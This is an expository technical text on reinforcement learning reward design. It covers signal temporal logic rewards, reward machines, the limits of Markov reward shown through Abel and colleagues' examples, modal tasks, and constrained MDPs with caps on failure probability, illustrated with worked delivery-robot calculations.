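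The method of Nägele and colleagues applies directly. The state must include the largest distance margin so far, the smallest charge margin so far and a clock. If each reward is the change in the last column, the rewards are −4, 1, 2, 1.3 and 0, which add up to 0.3. The agent is rewarded for approaching the dock long before it arrives.

The score depends on the units. A run with margins of 0.8 metres and 0.3 units of charge scores 0.3 and beats a run with margins of 0.2 metres and 0.9 units, which scores 0.2. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the scores become 0.3 and 0.9, and the order reverses. The designer therefore has to decide how many centimetres count as much as one unit of charge.

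A policy can also have a high average score and still fail often. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 10 in a fifth of episodes and −1 in the rest. The second averages 1.2 but violates the formula in 80% of episodes. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* maximises the probability of satisfying the formula and reports average robustness only as an additional measure.

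### Turning formulas into rewards

Margins can guide an agent even when a task can only succeed or fail. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (2023), Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues encoded "reach the region within a set number of steps" as an automaton with one state per step and a reject state for missing the deadline. The agent earns a fixed reward for success and a bonus whenever the estimated distance to the goal falls.

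Like the intermediate rewards of Toro Icarte and colleagues, these bonuses don't change which policies are best, as long as every failed episode ends with the same assigned distance. Deadlines easily meet this condition because all failures end in the reject state. On a slippery 6 × 6 grid with a deadline of 15 steps, the agent with bonuses learned to succeed every time, and did so sooner than agents with three other rewards. An agent trained on robustness scores came next, but its results were unstable.

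Giving the score itself as the reward at every step is riskier. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds monitors from a version of LTL in which every statement has a value between 0 and 1. The monitors store running minimums and maximums in registers, and at each step they give the formula's current value as the reward, whereas Nägele and colleagues would give the change in that value. Suppose a pole's balance is 0.9 for nine steps and 0.1 on the tenth. Rewarding the running minimum at each step gives a total of 9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 8.2. A pole that stays at 0.5 for all ten steps gets only 5, although its lowest balance is much higher.

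Adalat and Belardinelli also define the combined state as the environment's state and the monitor's state, without the register values. An agent that sees only those two can't tell whether the running minimum is 1 or 3, which caused the problem in the opening example.

They tested the graded monitors in 12 environments against Boolean monitors, which reward only full satisfaction, and against each environment's handwritten reward. The graded monitors had higher average task completion during training than the Boolean ones in every environment except a frozen lake, where the Boolean monitor led 62% to 59%. The gain was large for swinging up a two-link pendulum (95% against 5%) but under 2 percentage points in four of the grid worlds. The handwritten reward did clearly better than the graded monitor in nine environments and clearly worse in only two, so the monitors mostly save design work,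 with somewhat worse performance.

Some formulas need more memory than a few registers provide. If a robot must return to a central area within 30 steps of every visit to an outer region, each visit starts its own countdown. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* handles this with a list that records each open obligation and its clock. The list grows as obligations accumulate, but the implementation limits its length and counts any obligation that doesn't fit as a failure. To encourage a safe margin, the machine gives partial credit to values close to a boundary, as if the sensors were noisy.

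The agent's reward is an average over the obligations, and the maximum expected return is 1. A policy that achieves this maximum satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below the maximum, a policy with a higher return can be less likely to satisfy the formula. For example, a policy that always meets one half of an "and" and never the other can get a return of about 0.5. A policy that meets both halves in 40% of episodes, and neither in the rest, gets only about 0.4, even though it is the only one of the two that ever satisfies the formula.

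The experiments covered a cart with a pole and four simulated robot arms or hands. The formula required a position to go above 3 and later below −3, while staying between −6 and 6 throughout. The best possible robustness was 1.5, reached by turning back at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the targets and the limits. The agents with reward machines soon satisfied the formula every time. The comparison agents, which saw up to 500 past positions or had a neural network with memory, matched them only on one robot arm.

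When the formula also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the comparison agents did much worse, while the agents with reward machines still satisfied it at optimal or nearly optimal rates. However, the two groups differed in reward as well as memory, because the comparison agents received the robustness score as their reward at every step. Testing an agent with the same rewards as the reward-machine agents, but with only a list of past positions as memory, would have shown how much the structured memory contributed.

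A simpler option is to keep an ordinary reward machine and use STL formulas as its events. The machine must recognise an event before the episode ends, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compute the range of robustness scores that are still possible. In the docking example, the range after step 2 has an upper limit of 2, the smallest charge margin so far, and no lower limit, since the battery could still run flat. Once the upper limit falls below zero, failure is certain.

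They used this to stop unproductive training episodes. A cart had to visit a region on its left and then settle in one on its right, with the pole upright. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart reached the left region and 10 in the right one, and some agents stayed on the left. An episode ended when a formula detected that the cart had remained on the left for 300 steps in a row. All ten training runs with this rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed near 800.

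On a 12 × 12 grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, agents with the reward machine scored 0.98 on average and ordinary agents scored 0.20. The STL formulas for this task only recorded whether the agent had the key and had opened the door, so the gain came from rewarding and remembering the stages of the task, which a reward machine without STL could also have done.

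## Rules about consistent choices and about what stays possible

A maintenance constraint can apply to how an agent behaves over time. For example, a patrol robot may circle a building in either direction as long as it never reverses. No position or direction violates this constraint by itself.

### Either choice, as long as it is consistent

The smallest task of this kind in Abel and colleagues has two states, left and right, and two actions, *a* and *b*. Either action moves the agent to the other state, so it alternates between the two forever. The rule is to choose a different action in each state. If the first letter of a policy's name is its action on the left and the second is its action on the right, *ab* and *ba* are acceptable, while *aa* and *bb* are not.

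Suppose the agent starts on the left. If it earns L for its action there and R for its action on the right, its return is

L + γR + γ²L + γ³R + … = (L + γR)/(1 − γ²).

Now add the returns of the two acceptable policies, and separately those of the other two. Each sum contains the rewards for *a* and *b* on the left and for *a* and *b* on the right exactly once, so

V(*ab*) + V(*ba*) = V(*aa*) + V(*bb*).

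If *ab* and *ba* are both optimal, the left side is twice the best return. Neither *aa* nor *bb* can exceed the best return, so both must equal it. So any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

The same problem arises in other environments. No Markov reward makes exactly two deterministic policies optimal if they differ in two or more states. If both policies visit every state, the actions of both are optimal everywhere, so any policy that mixes them is also optimal. If one policy never visits some state, changing its action there doesn't change its total reward and gives a third optimal policy. Abel and Ho state that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. That is true if at least two states have more than one available action. The original theorem is only that such environments exist.

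The patrol robot has the same problem. It passes through every cell of its loop in either direction, so if both patrols are optimal, both moves are optimal in every cell. A robot that shuttles between two neighbouring cells then does as well as one that completes the loop. As Abel and colleagues explain, whether "clockwise" is the right move depends on which way the robot was already going.

Another of their tasks is "always move in the same direction" on an open grid, with four acceptable policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the robot may start in any cell, any reward that makes all four policies optimal makes every policy optimal. If the robot instead always starts in the bottom left corner and never slips, a reward for moving right along the bottom row and up the left-hand column keeps it going straight, because its cell shows which way it has been moving.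 But such a reward cannot determine what the robot would do in cells it never visits.

Adding memory to the state lets rewards express all three tasks. If the state records the agent's last action, the reward can be 1 whenever the next action differs from it (in the two-state task) or repeats it (on the grid). For the patrol, the state instead records the direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, *ab* and *ba* then have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and *aa* and *bb* have a return of 0. The agent may still pick its first action at random, but after that it has to alternate. The two states become five, and the grid has at most five times as many states as before. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two-state preferences violate one of their axioms. They also cite a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others that resolves the example with a richer state.

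Memory does not help with every rule about choices. In another two-state example, the only acceptable policy is *ba*, but an agent that chooses *b* in the left state never reaches the right state. The policies *ba* and *bb* therefore produce identical trajectories, and the state has no difference to record.

Markov rewards also cannot express a rule that requires randomness, but for a different reason. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since some deterministic policy is always at least as good. A reward that depends on past moves could favor using each move once in every three rounds, but an opponent could then predict the third move.

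### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues' three notions of a task differ in what the designer has to write down and in what the reward then has to match:

| Task | What the designer provides | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | A list of deterministic policies | Make every listed policy optimal and every other policy worse |
| Ordering of policies | Comparisons between policies | Put their expected returns from the start in the same order |
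| Ordering of trajectories | Comparisons between trajectories of *N* steps | Put their discounted returns over *N* steps in the same order |

Both orderings may be partial, so a designer can rank a few policies and leave the rest unranked. A set of acceptable policies is an ordering of policies with only two ranks. No Markov reward can express the two-state rule in any of the three forms. For two-step trajectories, the proof uses the same sum with only the first two rewards.

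Abel and colleagues also consider a looser test, in which every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one but the acceptable policies need not be equally good. Suppose the rule is only "don't choose *b* in both states", so that *aa*, *ab* and *ba* are all acceptable. If these three have equal returns, the equation above implies that *bb* has the same return, so the strict test fails. But with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b* gives returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 to the acceptable policies and 0 to *bb*, which passes the looser test. It also introduces a preference for *aa* that the designer never expressed, and an agent that maximises this reward will always choose *aa*. The original rule fails even the looser test, because *ab* and *ba* cannot both beat *aa* and *bb* when the two pairs have the same total.

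### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

For a given environment, a computer can settle whether a suitable reward exists. Let ρ(*s*, *x*) be the expected number of times a policy takes action *x* in state *s*, with an action at step *t* counting as γᵗ. The policy's expected return is then

V = sum over all *s* and *x* of ρ(*s*, *x*) × *r*(*s*, *x*).

The environment and the policy determine every ρ, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards. Requirements such as "these two policies have equal returns" become linear equations and inequalities, and finding rewards that satisfy them is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

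For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues set up the program as follows:

- All acceptable policies must have the same return.
- Every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state must return at least ε less. They call these policies the fringe.
- The program looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If ε can be positive, the program outputs the rewards. Otherwise no Markov reward expresses the task.

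Using the fringe keeps the program small. With ten states and three actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 20 neighbours. Comparing acceptable policies with the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. Such a path cannot leave the acceptable set, since the first step outside would land on the fringe and lower the return. Every path therefore ends at an acceptable policy. A path that starts from an unacceptable policy must cross the fringe to get there, so that policy is no better than some fringe policy and hence worse than all the acceptable ones.

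In the two-state task, the fringe consists of *aa* and *bb*. The program requires

V(*aa*) + ε ≤ V(*ab*) and V(*bb*) + ε ≤ V(*ba*).

Adding these inequalities gives V(*aa*) + V(*bb*) + 2ε ≤ V(*ab*) + V(*ba*). Since V(*aa*) + V(*bb*) = V(*ab*) + V(*ba*), ε cannot be positive, and the program reports that no reward exists.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest that such an answer may mean the state leaves out something the task needs. A designer could then add memory and run the program again. The method is less practical for designing rewards, because the designer must know the environment's transition probabilities and already have a list of acceptable policies. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, but a description that orders every policy can be enormous. The rewards must also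 be free to take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether any such reward fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Abel and colleagues tried one of these designed rewards on their grid with the goal and the fire, where the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Under the two acceptable policies, which were extremely cautious, an agent next to the fire chose a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Q-learning soon matched one of these policies with the designed reward, but ended up slightly further from them with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The designed reward had an advantage because it was designed from the acceptable policies, and the experiment measured closeness to those policies.

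### How many random tasks a reward can express

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by running the program on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The environment typically had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set usually contained two policies. They varied one feature at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed.

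In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became more different from one another. More tasks passed the looser test than the strict one. Abel and colleagues consider the effect of differences between policies perhaps the most striking trend, but they caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

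The mixing argument explains why both trends should appear under the strict test. A single acceptable policy leaves nothing to mix, but when two policies that differ in several states are both optimal, policies that mix their actions are always optimal too. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, and a randomly chosen pair differs in only one state 10% of the time. Three policies can be the only optimal ones only if they all differ in the same single state, and three randomly chosen policies do so about 0.1% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to the tasks people set, because nobody chooses acceptable policies at random. Many practical tasks amount to a list of good actions for each state, and a Markov reward can express any such list if the agent visits every state.

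### Limits in place of memory

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the two original states and uses two rewards with a lower limit on each expected return. The first reward is 1 for every *b*, with a limit of 2. The second is −1 for every *b*, with a limit of −8. Together they require the discounted number of *b*s to lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows:

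| Policy | Discounted number of *b*s | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0 | No |
| *ab* | 4.74 | Yes |
| *ba* | 5.26 | Yes |
| *bb* | 10 | No |

Miura proves that limits of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have exactly the same values of ρ. This requires at most one limit per unacceptable policy. When policies may randomise, the stricter condition is that no unacceptable policy's values of ρ can be a weighted average of those for the acceptable policies.

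An agent that tosses a coin at every step has a discounted number of *b*s of 5, well within the limits, yet it repeats its previous action half the time. Adding more limits wouldn't exclude it, because its values of ρ are exactly halfway between those of *ab* and *ba*. The limits therefore enforce the rule only if the agent has to be deterministic. If the state instead includes the last action, the coin-tossing agent earns 4.5 and a consistent one earns 9.

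### One reward for several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove this with a task in which the agent should choose *a* in state X and *b* in state Y. In the first environment, *a* keeps the agent where it is and *b* moves it to the other state, so the agent settles in X. In the second, the effects are swapped, so the same choices make it settle in Y. If the reward depends only on the state, it must be higher in X for the first environment and higher in Y for the second.

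This conflict disappears if the reward can depend on the action, since a reward of 1 for *a* in X and for *b* in Y works in both environments. But this only works if the right actions are the same in every environment, and they often aren't when a task concerns what the agent is able to do.

### Being able to return

Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and study them alongside tasks that have several objectives or involve risk. In a modal task, the agent's score depends on what it could have done as well as on what it did. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but returning must stay possible. LTL cannot express this, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trajectory. Computation tree logic can express many such conditions, because its formulas also cover other ways events could continue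 from a state.

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function

R◇(*s*, *a*, τ),

where τ is the environment's transition function, meaning the probabilities of every possible move. For example, a modal reward might pay 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent cannot get back to the start.

Their theorem has two parts. In any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous". The first part is easy to prove, because once τ is fixed, R◇(*s*, *a*, τ) depends only on the state and action, so it already is an ordinary reward. The second part follows directly from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous exactly when some ordinary reward can replace it in every environment. A separate argument must still show that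 a given task is not vacuous.

Suppose a robot can leave its starting room for room A or room B. In one building the door of room A locks behind the robot, and in another the door of room B does. One policy enters A and the other enters B, and each then stays where it is. Neither tries the door, so each policy produces the same trajectory in both buildings. An ordinary reward therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both, but under the instruction, B is better in the first building and A is better in the second.

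Adding memory doesn't solve this, because even a reward that depends on the complete history gives the same return to identical histories. The missing information is how the doors work, which the robot's history doesn't include unless the robot has tried them.

A designer who knows the building can work out which rooms allow a return and penalise the others, without adding memory to the state. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped. Their objection is weaker where a model of the environment already exists. For instance, a designer who has computed a shield's safe set already knows the answer to one modal question.

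Modal instructions can also make an agent more robust. If a simulator underestimates how easily a robot slips, a robot trained to avoid unsafe states may work right next to them. A robot trained to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one keeps some distance. Skalse and Abate view research on avoiding side effects similarly, since it often aims to preserve what an agent could still do.

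### Learning what is possible

Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns the modal facts. The designer adds one or more side tasks, called affordances, each with its own reward and discount factor. The agent estimates the best return it could get on each side task from every state, and the main reward can depend on those estimates.

To keep a return possible, the side task pays 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor close to 1. Write V₁(*s*′) for its best value from the next state *s*′. The main reward is then

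R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × tanh(V₁(*s*′)),

where R is the reward for the base task and tanh is a function that is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values. In a locked room V₁ is 0, so the robot earns nothing for working there. The formula relies on base rewards that are never negative. If each step of the task cost 1, entering a locked room would reduce that cost to zero, and the robot would have a reason to get trapped.

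To keep the agent away from danger, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the agent subtracts V₁(*s*′) from its base reward. If an episode ends in the unsafe state, the penalty is 1 when the agent could enter it on the next step, 0.24 when it is five steps away and 0.04 when it is ten steps away. The penalty applies even if the agent never approaches the unsafe state.

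The agent can learn all these values together. Q-learning can estimate how well the robot could return to the start while the robot does something else. The main reward is calculated from the estimates for the side tasks, so it becomes more accurate as they improve. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments if the agent keeps exploring every action, but they don't prove or test this. They also suggest a variant in which the reward depends on logical formulas about what the agent can reach and with what probability. The agent would learn whether each formula is true using a 2020 method by Yu Wang and colleagues.

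Exploration is the main difficulty. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent that mostly takes the actions that currently seem best may neglect the parts of the environment where it would learn about its side tasks. Requiring the agent to stay able to return also conflicts with learning how to stay able to return. Without a map or earlier data, a robot learns that a door locks behind it by going through, so it needs someone to let it out or a simulator in which getting trapped does no harm.

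## A cap on the probability of failure

A designer may tolerate some failures but limit how often they happen. Suppose a delivery robot should be on time as often as possible while breaking a rule, such as a speed limit in a hospital corridor, in at most 1% of episodes. It has a safe route and a fast one:

| Policy | On time | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always fast | 1 | 0.04 |
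| Fast a quarter of the time, otherwise safe | 0.7 | 0.01 |

If the robot takes the fast route with probability *q*, it is on time with probability 0.6 + 0.4*q* and breaks the rule with probability 0.04*q*. The cap limits *q* to 0.25, so the best policy picks a route at random before each episode and takes the fast one a quarter of the time. The robot is then on time with probability 0.7.

Now try to produce this policy with a reward of 1 for arriving on time and a penalty of *c* for a violation. The expected return is

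0.6 + (0.4 − 0.04*c*)*q*.

If *c* is below 10, the robot should always take the fast route, and if *c* is above 10, it should always take the safe one. At exactly 10, every value of *q* gives a return of 0.6, so the robot may choose the right mixture, or it may take the fast route every time and break the rule four times as often as the cap allows.

Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because any expected utility over trajectories is still linear in *q*, as it was for the cleaning robot that was allowed to get wet in at most 10% of runs.

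### The axioms that a cap breaks

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences an expected utility can represent. The preferences compare lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Here the outcomes are trajectories. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
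- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose average puts all lotteries in the right order. (A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, about time.)

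The cap on violations breaks independence. The safe route is better than the fast one because the fast one exceeds the cap. Mixing each route with the safe one, with a weight of three quarters on the safe one, reverses this order. The safe route mixed with itself is still on time with probability 0.6, while the fast route mixed with the safe one is within the cap and on time with probability 0.7.

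Bowling and colleagues show the same for constrained MDPs in general, where an agent maximises one expected return while others must stay within limits. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice:

| History | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the average of *r*₁ while keeping the average of *r*₂ at 0 or more. Let A be an equal mixture of RL and RR, and let B be LL:

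| Lottery | Average *r*₁ | Average *r*₂ | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. Once each is mixed with RR, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing B is better because it has the higher *r*₁, so independence fails.

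For continuity, keep A and compare it with an equal mixture of LR and RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. That mixture is worse than A but better than LL, which breaks the limit. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LL to be exactly as good as the middle option. But A is already at the limit, so adding any LL at all breaks it and makes the result worse than the middle option. With no LL, the result is A, which is better. No proportion gives a tie. (The printed version of this example uses RR as the worst option, which must be a slip, because RR satisfies the limit.)

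### A linear program over visits

If the designer knows the environment's probabilities, a linear program solves a constrained MDP exactly. Abel and colleagues' program took the visit frequencies ρ(*s*, *x*) of each policy as given and searched for rewards. Here the rewards *r* and costs *c* are given, and the program searches for the frequencies. It maximises

sum of ρ(*s*, *x*) × *r*(*s*, *x*)

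subject to

sum of ρ(*s*, *x*) × *c*(*s*, *x*) ≤ limit.

The program also requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from earlier visits. The best policy then takes action *x* in state *s* with probability equal to *x*'s share of the visits to *s*. For the delivery robot, the frequencies are the probabilities of the two routes, and the program returns 0.75 and 0.25.

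Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that a stationary policy is still enough, as in ordinary MDPs, but it may have to randomise in up to *n* states when there are *n* limits. Unlike in ordinary MDPs, the best policy can also depend on where episodes start. If half of the robot's episodes began at an entrance from which the fast route was harmless, the 1% cap over all episodes would let it take the risky fast route in half of the episodes that began at the other entrance.

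Randomising can be hard to defend. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees, and points out that self-driving cars would raise the same questions of accountability. However, if randomness is ruled out, the delivery robot's best policy is the safe route, which is on time with probability only 0.6. In larger problems, even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard.

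A cap on the chance of any violation during an episode also needs the failure flag, so that repeated violations count once. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, prove that with this flag, some mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal. To find it, they give the agent a reward of λ for staying safe and search for the smallest λ that makes it safe enough. For the delivery robot, the search ends at λ = 10, where the two routes have equal value, and the cap determines the proportions in which they are mixed.

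Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies can be "controversial". If every safe action greatly reduces the reward, the best policy may choose an action that will probably break the rule. For example, if a blocked corridor makes the safe route very slow in one episode out of a hundred, the robot can deliberately break the rule in all of those episodes and still stay within the cap. A regulator who meant the cap to allow only for accidents would have to forbid deliberate violations separately.

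### Learning the price of a violation

When the probabilities are unknown, the usual method is to learn a penalty together with the policy. The agent maximises the Lagrangian

on-time rate − λ × (violation rate − 0.01),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". The price rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

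Suppose the penalty for failure rises by 0.1 for each percentage point the failure probability is above the cap, and falls by 0.1 for each point below it. The robot always chooses the best route under the current penalty. At a penalty of 9.95 it takes the fast route, which is 3 points over the cap, so the penalty rises to 10.25. It then takes the safe route, which is 1 point under, and the penalty falls to 10.15, 10.05 and finally 9.95, where the cycle starts again. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of four, so on average it meets the cap exactly. But whenever training stops, the current policy either always takes the safe route or always takes the fast one.

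Most guarantees for this method therefore apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that using this mixture requires storing every policy and picking one at random, and that the chosen policy may badly violate the constraint. Setting the penalty for failure to its final value of 10 doesn't help either, because the routes then have equal value.

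Szepesvári recommends changing the policy in small steps while adjusting the penalty for failure quickly. In a simulation with two actions, this converged to the right mixture. When the penalty changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Most papers on the subject used a slowly changing penalty.

Lu and colleagues stop the swings by giving the agent a small bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. The best policy for each penalty is then unique and changes smoothly with the penalty. With a weight of 0.01 on the bonus, the delivery robot takes the fast route exactly a quarter of the time at a penalty of about 10.27. The straight-line argument doesn't apply here because the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the trajectory. In their own two-action test, a standard method oscillated while theirs converged. They prove that the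 final policy comes within any chosen error ε of the best return and of the limit. From a good initial policy, the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many.

Changing the penalty on failure effectively gives the agent a new reward in every round. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes a broad class of such problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the rewards. No single stationary reward can express these goals, but the policy player can still use ordinary reinforcement learning to choose its policy in each round.

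Swings also occur in larger tasks with neural networks. The ordinary penalty weight responds only to accumulated violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used a method from control engineering to address this, adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. They achieved the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

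Later tests were less encouraging. In *Saute RL* (2022), this method performed about the same as a plain Lagrangian one even after careful tuning. On a simulated driving task, its average safety cost during training was 13.7, against 19.9 for an agent with no constraint, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 68 for the unconstrained agent. An agent whose state included its remaining safety budget averaged 0.2, with only slightly worse task performance. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports up to 74% fewer violations with a newer controller that also estimates disturbances. In standard methods, according to *CSPO* (2026), a high starting penalty weight often makes the agent too cautious, while a low one can lead to long periods of violations.

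### Staying within the cap during training

A guarantee about average violations can still allow individual episodes to exceed the limit. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, where episodes below the limit offset those above it, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. In 1,000 rounds of the price cycle above, the robot takes the fast route 250 times, each time exceeding the cap by 0.03. Its soft violation is zero, but its hard violation is 250 × 0.03 = 7.5 and grows as the cycle repeats.

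Keeping every training episode within the cap takes extra knowledge, usually a policy already known to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a method that mixes such a baseline with the policy the agent wants to try. If *w* is a cautious upper estimate of the new policy's violation rate and *b* is a known bound for the baseline, the agent uses the baseline with probability

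(*w* − 0.01)/(*w* − *b*)

whenever *w* is above the cap. For the delivery robot, the baseline is the safe route, so *b* = 0. Before it has any data on the fast route, *w* = 1 and it tries that route in only 1% of episodes. Once it can bound the risk at 0.1, it can do so 10% of the time. As *w* approaches the true value of 0.04, the share of fast trips approaches 25%, the best possible.

Learning is slow if the baseline is close to the cap. If the robot knows only that its baseline fails in at most 0.9% of episodes, it can at first try the fast route in only about one of every 1,000 episodes. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore starts by looking for a safer baseline, while staying within the cap. Let *d* be the initial baseline's margin below the cap and *m* the largest margin any policy achieves. Over *T* episodes, the agent's total loss compared with the best permitted policy grows roughly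 as √*T*/*m* + 1/(*dm*). An earlier bound for small margins grew as √*T*/*d*². Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always respects the cap can do substantially better than theirs.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends guarantees for every episode to problems with too many states to list in a table, again starting from a known safe policy. In all this work, the guarantee applies to the expected cost of each episode, so an individual run may still exceed the limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

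Checking that a trained policy meets a 1% cap also takes many test runs. By a theorem in *SPoRt* (2025), if a policy keeps the rule in all *N* test runs, its violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For a 1% cap and 95% confidence, this requires 299 runs without a violation. A policy that breaks the rule in exactly 1% of episodes would pass this test only 5% of the time, while one that breaks it in 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The theoretically best policy breaks the rule as often as the cap allows, so a designer who has to demonstrate compliance should aim for a violation rate well below the cap.

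### Putting the rule strictly first

A lexicographic objective ranks goals in strict order and uses lower goals only to break ties. If following the rule comes first, the robot compares policies by their probability of violating it and considers punctuality only when those probabilities are equal. It always takes the safe route, even if the fast route would break the rule only once in a million episodes.

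*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives such objectives an axiomatic basis. It builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, correspond to expected utilities that are lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. The paper adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a specified catastrophic outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. With this axiom, two numbers are enough. A safe trajectory scores (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility, and a catastrophic one scores (−1, 0), regardless of its reward before failing. The safe route averages (0, 0.6). The fast route's first number averages −0.04, so it ranks below the safe route regardless of punctuality.

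These objectives violate continuity but satisfy independence. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a deterministic stationary policy can be optimal from every starting state. Their proof assumes both numbers are discounted, so it doesn't directly cover an undiscounted probability of failure.

They acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that nobody would trade off, and that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known environment. In this example, any penalty above 10 also makes the robot take the safe route. So does a cap of zero, but no route can satisfy that cap if every route carries some risk. The lexicographic robot would then take the least risky route.

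When an agent has to learn the risks, two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so small errors in estimating the first objective could decide every choice and leave the second with no influence. Kyle Wray and colleagues addressed this in 2015 by permitting a specified loss in the first objective. Later algorithms by Skalse and others provably converge under certain assumptions, but *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that they do not guarantee safety during learning. A robot that will eventually put the rule first may therefore break it many times while learning which actions are risky.

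### Is a threshold irrational?

A defender of the axioms can object that the cap may conflict with the delivery robot's plan once the robot has made its random choice. If the choice is "fast", the robot faces a 4% risk and would reject the fast route if it applied the cap again. It would then always take the safe route and arrive on time only 60% of the time. To reach 70%, it has to take the fast route on the grounds that it would have taken the safe one had the choice come out differently. Preferences that satisfy independence avoid this conflict, since a plan that is best before the random choice is still best afterwards.

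The cap also allows violations within its limit for any gain in punctuality, however small. If the fast route were on time with probability 0.61 instead of 1, the robot would still take it a quarter of the time, gaining only one extra punctual delivery for every four violations.

But the axioms describe preferences over single episodes, while a regulator usually cares about the record of a whole fleet. If the outcome is a record of 10,000 deliveries, an expected utility can heavily penalise more than 100 violations. The robots then need a shared count of violations and should become more careful as it approaches 100. This approach satisfies the axioms again but requires a far larger state. Capping each robot's violation probability is a simpler way to pursue much the same aim.

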